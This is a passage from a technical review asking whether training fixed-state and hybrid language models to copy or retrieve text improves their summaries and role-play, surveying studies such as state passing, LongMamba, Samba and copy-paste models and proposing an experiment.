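Another obstacle to retrieval is that fixed-state models are usually trained on short texts, starting each with a state of zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that such models fail on long inputs because these produce states unlike any that arose in training. In a Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the numbers in the state were spread almost twice as widely at the 8,192nd token as at the 2,048th. Models that failed on long texts were also affected too strongly by the first tokens, which should hardly matter thousands of words later.

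Their remedy, state passing, starts nine in ten training texts with the state left by another text. The rest start with a state of zeros, so that the model can also process a text with nothing before it. The training texts don't need to be any longer. After 500 further training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models that had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens could process texts of 128,000 tokens without their predictions breaking down.

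State passing also improved copying. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a 45-million-parameter Mamba-2 model from scratch on random strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 300 tokens. The model copied 27% of the characters correctly after ordinary training and 47% with state passing.

The researchers used a related method for the passkey test, in which the model must find a five-digit number among repeated filler sentences. At the end of a passkey text, the model's state contains the passkey, so passing that state on would give the next text the wrong number. Instead, they started the model on each text from a state of random numbers, matched to the average and spread of the states it normally reaches. After training this way on passkey texts of 2,048 tokens, a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens.

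As in Mamba's million-token test, the memory lasts a very long time but is small, since five digits take only about 17 bits.

State passing also helped on BABILong, a benchmark of questions about simple facts scattered through long texts. The researchers used it while training a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 further on ordinary text, with no copying exercises. The model then did better than the original at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, both with only a few worked examples in its prompt and after training on the benchmark's own questions.

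## Do the gains reach summarisation and role-play?

No published study appears to have trained a model to copy and then measured its summaries or its role-play, so nobody knows whether the gains from copy training reach these tasks. Indirect evidence suggests any gain in summarisation would be small. Several changes that greatly improved retrieval improved summaries only a little, and in one case summaries got worse. Even indirect evidence is scarce for role-play.

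### One story, four tasks

Suppose a user and a model are writing a story together. In turn 12, Mara, a ship's pilot, mentions that she can't swim. In turn 60 she borrows 400 crowns from her cousin Tomas, in turn 140 she repays 250, and in turn 210 he forgives the rest. In turn 300 the user writes that the ferry is leaving the quay and Tomas is shouting at her to jump aboard.

| Task | Request | What a good answer needs |
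|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat turn 12 | Every word of turn 12, in order |
| Lookup | "What did Mara say about swimming?" | One fact, which the word "swimming" points to |
| Summary | "Sum up Mara's dealings with Tomas" | Three turns, combined into one conclusion |
| Role-play | Mara's next line | One fact, which nothing in the request mentions |

The summary needs a sentence such as "Mara no longer owes Tomas anything", which appears nowhere in the story. The model has to find three turns out of 300 and infer that together they settle the debt. A copying mechanism could supply the names and amounts but not the conclusion.

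In the role-play, turn 300 repeats none of the important words of turn 12, so an induction head has nothing to match. A transformer still has its entries for turn 12, but its query has to connect jumping for a ferry with being unable to swim. A fixed-state model must have kept that fact for 288 turns without any sign that it would matter, as in the lookup tasks where the key comes last, though the fact takes very little storage. The ability to copy the story may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for having Mara refuse to jump.

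Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order. These are poor measures of whether a model combined the facts correctly. If the reference is "Mara owes Tomas nothing" and the model writes "Mara owes Tomas money", ROUGE-1 is 75 because three of the four words match.

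### A recurrent network that copies well

Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2019) were probably the first to test the same design on both copy tasks and summarisation, in *Rotational Unit of Memory*. Their recurrent unit rotates its state at each step by an angle that depends on the input and the previous state, so it shares the main advantage of unitary networks. It can also accumulate rotations across steps, which gives it a second memory.

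The new unit solved the copying memory problem with a delay of 500, while the LSTM stayed at the memoryless baseline. An earlier version (Dangovski, Jing and Soljačić, 2017) had solved it with a delay of 1,000. In a recall test, the network read 50 characters of letter-digit pairs and had to return the digit that followed a given letter. The new unit scored 100% and the LSTM 20.5%.

Dangovski and colleagues then trained new networks to summarise news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. One recurrent network read the first 400 tokens of a story and another wrote the summary. They replaced the LSTM in one or both of these networks.

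| Reads the story | Writes the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM | 39.11 | 16.86 | 35.86 |
| LSTM | Rotational unit | 39.54 | 16.92 | 36.21 |
| Rotational unit | LSTM | 36.34 | 15.24 | 33.16 |
| Rotational unit | Rotational unit | 35.01 | 14.69 | 32.02 |

The best version gained 0.43 points on ROUGE-1, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.25. The paper also quotes scores for a 2017 LSTM network of the same kind, which reached 39.53 on ROUGE-1, 17.28 on ROUGE-2 and 36.38 on ROUGE-L, so there was no gain over LSTMs in general.

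The experiment doesn't isolate memory either, because every version kept attention over the whole input and a pointer that could copy words straight from the story, so the summary didn't depend on what the recurrent state had retained. A long memory should help most in reading the story, but the new unit did worse there. Some of that loss may come from state size, because the two weaker versions had states of 360 numbers and the others 256. The network that used the rotational unit only for writing also scored lower with 360 numbers, at 37.44.

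Dangovski and colleagues suggest that attention already gives the reading network its long memory. Their results on bAbI, a set of questions about short artificial stories, support this. The rotational unit answered 79.0% correctly without attention and the LSTM 67.2%, but both scored 80.1% once attention was added.

Their best settings for summarisation also switched off the accumulated rotations. The unit had scored only 18.5% on the 50-character recall test without those rotations, so the summariser lacked the part that the unit had needed to pass.

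Results on stories from the website *Science Daily* were mixed. The LSTM did better when a good summary mostly repeated the story's opening sentences (68.83 against 65.56 on ROUGE-1), although this is the summarisation task closest to copying. The rotational unit did better, at 37.01 against 32.91, when the networks were trained only on the news stories and then tested on *Science Daily*.

### Samba's two results come from two models

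*Samba* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid model that alternates Mamba layers with attention limited to the last 2,048 tokens. The paper reports perfect recall of a passkey in texts of up to 256,000 tokens and better summaries of long reports. The two results come from different models, so they don't show that the passkey training improved the summaries.

The passkey model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 500 steps on passkey texts of about 4,000 tokens. A model of similar size with only the limited attention, trained the same way, stayed at around 30% accuracy. The model that wrote the summaries had 3.8 billion parameters and received ordinary instruction tuning but no passkey training. Ren and colleagues compared it with Phi-3-mini, a transformer of the same size.

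| Test | Average length in tokens | Samba | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport (government reports), ROUGE-L | 11,533 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| SQuALITY (short stories), ROUGE-L | 7,974 | 21.2 | 21.6 |

Phi-3-mini's attention also reaches back only 2,048 tokens, so Samba's Mamba layers may explain the gain on government reports by carrying information from further back. But Samba gained nothing on the stories, which are nearly four times as long as that window. Samba was also better on tests that need no long memory, such as school mathematics problems (87.6% against 82.5%), so general ability could account for some of the difference.

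Ren and colleagues ran one direct test of transfer, between two recall tasks. They gave the passkey-trained model the phone-book test without further training, and it could not recall numbers from beyond its 2,048-token window. Both tests require remembering numbers, but the phone book contains far more of them. If training on one number-recall task doesn't carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to help much with summaries.

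### Better retention without any training

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, changed how existing models forget and left their weights alone, so any improvement must come from better use of the state. They found that most of Mamba's channels track only nearby text, while a few keep information for the whole length of a training text. On longer inputs those few fail as well. The fraction of the state's content that survives $L$ tokens is

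$$\exp\Big(A \sum_{t=1}^{L} \Delta_t\Big)$$

where $A$ is negative and $\Delta_t$ is the step size that Mamba computes for each token. If half the content survives 2,000 tokens, only about 0.0015% survives 32,000.

Their remedy applies only to the long-memory channels. When a token's step size falls below a threshold, the channel skips the token, so the channel's content neither changes nor decays. They set the threshold so that the total decay over a long text is about the same as over a training text.

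The change improved retrieval greatly in Zamba2, a hybrid with 1.2 billion parameters, which went from never finding a number hidden in 32,000 tokens of essays to finding it 73% of the time. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tests, the gains on summaries were much smaller. The table separates LongBench's two English summarisation sets, GovReport and the news collection MultiNews, from the other 11 sets, which include question answering, classification and code completion.

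| Model | Summaries, before | Summaries, after | Other tests, before | Other tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion | 7.8 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| Zamba2, 1.2 billion | 7.4 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 19.3 |

The summaries and the other tests use different measures, so their points aren't equivalent. Still, scores on the other tests more than doubled in the two pure Mamba models, while the summary scores rose by about a third in one and four fifths in the other. Ye and colleagues also chose one of the method's settings by its average score on these same tests, which probably inflates the results a little.

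All of these summaries were poor. A larger fixed-state model, Falcon-Mamba with 7 billion parameters, averaged 22.3 on the three English summarisation sets of the full benchmark and 23.7 with the change. Three transformers of the same size from 2023 averaged between 24.6 and 26.0. With the change, the fixed-state model was only about one to two points behind, a far smaller gap than on phone books. Either summaries depend less on exact recall or ROUGE is too blunt to show the difference, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

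### A built-in copier

Instead of training a model to copy, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave it a part that copies. Besides choosing a token from its vocabulary, the model can point to an earlier position in the text and output the token it finds there. The probability of the next token $v$ is a mixture of the two:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

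The model computes $\lambda$, the weight on copying, afresh for every token. It learns when to copy from next-token training alone, without copying exercises.

They trained pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with this part and one without, for each of three kinds of attention. The kind that covers only the last 256 tokens has difficulty with distant text, as fixed-state models do, though none of the three is a fixed-state model. The hybrid mixes layers of that kind with layers of full attention. They tested the models on finding a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and then on LongBench's summarisation tests.

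| Attention | Number found, ordinary | Number found, with copier | Summaries, ordinary | Summaries, with copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Hybrid | 58.2 | 83.6 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

Larger gains on retrieval didn't always come with larger gains on summaries. The 256-token model gained 85 points on retrieval and 4.4 on summaries, while the hybrid gained 25 and 5.6. With full attention, retrieval improved slightly and summaries got worse.

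Where summaries improved, much of the gain may come from better training of the whole network rather than from copying. In an ordinary model, the training signal has to pass through the final layer that scores the vocabulary, and most of it gets lost there. The copier gives the signal a second route. When Godey and Artzi blocked that route but left the copier in place, most of the copier's benefits disappeared. Models with the copier also became better at predicting tokens they didn't copy.

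Mamba-Transformer hybrids also improved recall more than commonsense reasoning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), they beat models built only from Mamba or only from limited attention by 29.5% on average in recall, but by 7.3% in commonsense reasoning.

### Training on summaries instead

Training on summaries may be a more direct way to improve work with long documents than training on copies. *Towards robust long-context understanding of large language model via active recap learning* (2026) compares the two in RWKV-5, a fixed-state model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it to recap earlier text, using either original passages mined from long articles or summaries of those passages written by an OpenAI model. It averaged 17.7 on LongBench with the original passages and 23.2 with the summaries. However,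 the summaries came from a much stronger model, so RWKV-5 may have learned from their quality as well as their form.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, November 2026) compares copies and summaries as the working memory of a reasoning model. Such models write out long chains of working and often get worse as the chain grows. Cao and Xie cut the chain at regular intervals and let the model continue from the question and a short piece of text. This text is limited in size, like the state of a recurrent network, but consists of words.

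Their first test was a list of 64 separate multiplication problems. They cut the working every 2,048 tokens and kept at most 256 tokens as the state.

| What the model continued from | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Everything it had written (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| A copy of the last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
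| A progress note written by a fixed rule and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Copying the end of the model's working did as well as an ordinary summary. The gain came from training the summariser. After training, 90.0% of summaries recorded which problems the model had finished, compared with 51.8% before. The list of problems is unusually easy to summarise because the problems are independent, so the model needs little information beyond its place in the list.

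The training itself is informative about copying. Cao and Xie rewarded the summariser when the reasoning model, working from the summary, predicted the same next tokens as it did with the full text. In practice this reward strongly favoured copying the last few hundred tokens. To discourage that, they gave each token $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max\big(0,\ \log p_{\text{full}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{tail}}(y_i)\big)$$

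where the first probability comes from the full text and the second from a copy of its tail. A token that the copied tail predicts just as well gets a weight of zero. Lindqvist and Orvieto's extra weighting rests on the same idea.

The method also worked on harder problems. With 32,000 tokens of reasoning, it beat both uncut reasoning (by up to 7.7 points) and the untrained summariser (by up to 12 points) in all nine combinations of models and tests. The tests scored answers to mathematics problems and puzzles, and nobody judged whether the summaries would be useful to a reader.

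Developers of large models also use training exercises that go beyond plain copying. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes adding exercises such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order, because ordinary text has few strong connections between distant passages. According to the report, these exercises significantly improved the models' use of distant information. To restore the order, a model must reproduce every paragraph and also work out how the paragraphs fit together.

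### Remembering a long conversation

The closest thing to a comparison of model types on role-play is a test of long conversations with an assistant. In *Recall with Reasoning*, Ma, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba to write a short summary of the relevant parts of a text before answering a question about it. They added 10,000 such examples to ordinary instruction tuning. On LongMemEval, which has questions about a user's past chats, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.6% to 27.6% with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Its score on summaries of short dialogues also rose, from 23.3 to 28.1. This is some evidence that training on summarising improves recall, but copy training would need recall to improve summarising.

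Ma and colleagues gave the same training to Phi-2, a transformer, and Hymba, a hybrid. They chose these models because their sizes and original training lengths were close to Mamba's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at 10,000 tokens.

| Question about | Mamba | Phi-2 (transformer) | Hymba (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 48.6 | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Something the assistant said | 44.6 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
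| The user's preferences | 10.0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Several chats combined | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| A fact that later changed | 33.3 | 5.1 | 35.9 |
| Times and dates | 24.1 | 4.5 | 22.6 |
| Weighted average | 27.6 | 18.5 | 24.8 |

The transformer was the best at finding a single statement and the worst at almost everything that required combining or updating statements, so it would have ranked first on a copy task. In Mara's story, a question about the debt to Tomas requires updating, because each of the three turns changes the answer.

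These models are old and small, and all three were originally trained on texts far shorter than 10,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for current models. At 100,000 tokens, Mamba scored 9.8%, Phi-2 0.4% and Hymba zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba is not comparable with the strongest transformers, which are trained on much longer texts.

Exact recall also seems to matter less for consistency than for facts. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares giving a model a whole conversation with giving it a list of facts condensed from that conversation. The whole conversation produced better factual recall on LongMemEval and LoCoMo. On PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers stay consistent with what users have revealed about themselves, using the condensed facts gave a score of 62.48%, narrowly ahead of GPT-OSS-120B with the whole conversation. This lends a little support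 to Goomba Lab's conjecture that a persistent summary suits a continuing conversation, though the benchmark tests consistency with the user's traits rather than those of a character the model plays.

### Role-play tests leave out the comparison

No published role-play test appears to compare fixed-state, hybrid and transformer models. *Character-R1* (2026), for example, compares its method with models from the Llama, GLM, GPT, Qwen, Gemini and Claude families, none of which is known to be recurrent or state-space. Many tests are also too short to strain a model's memory. The simulated conversations in *CPO* (2025) last 15 turns each.

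Researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the consistency of a dialogue as a way to track long-term memory. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) separates remembering from "being like the same persona", which also depends on style, on judging what is still true and on respecting the character's limits. The separation seems right, because Mara could refuse to jump in a voice that isn't hers, or leap aboard while sounding like herself. CharacterBench, a set of 22,859 examples that *Thinking in Character* (2025) uses, also scores memory separately from a character's attributes and behaviour.

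Two newer benchmarks come closer to what the experiment needs. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) introduces LongEvoRoleBench, in which a model writes a character's next line given how the story has changed that character so far. Its long dialogues come from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. Models have probably seen plenty of text about these characters in training, so they may write a good line without remembering much of the dialogue. LoCoMo-Plus, which *T-Mem* (2026) uses, tests recall with cues that share a cause or a storyline with the answer but not its wording, as the ferry does with Mara's remark about swimming. It extends LoCoMo. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), two language models write LoCoMo's conversations from invented personas and timelines, and people then correct them.

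An experiment to answer the question would start with a transformer, a fixed-state model and a hybrid, all the same size and trained on the same data. Three versions of each would continue training, one on ordinary text, one on text with repeated passages, and one on text with summaries in place of the repeats. Every version would train on the same number of tokens and then receive the same role-play training. Each would need several runs.

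The test stories would use invented characters. An early turn would establish a fact, and a scene 50, 200 or 800 turns later would depend on it. Only half of these scenes would repeat words from the early turn. In a control version, the user would restate the fact just before the scene. A model that still ignored the fact would be failing to act on it rather than to remember it. Judges who didn't know which model had written a reply would score its use of the fact separately from the character's voice.

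Copy training might help only in the scenes that repeat the early wording. That would match its effect on documents, where it improved extraction much more than question answering. If it helped in the other scenes, and by more than summary training did, that would be good evidence that copying practice teaches a model something useful for role-play.
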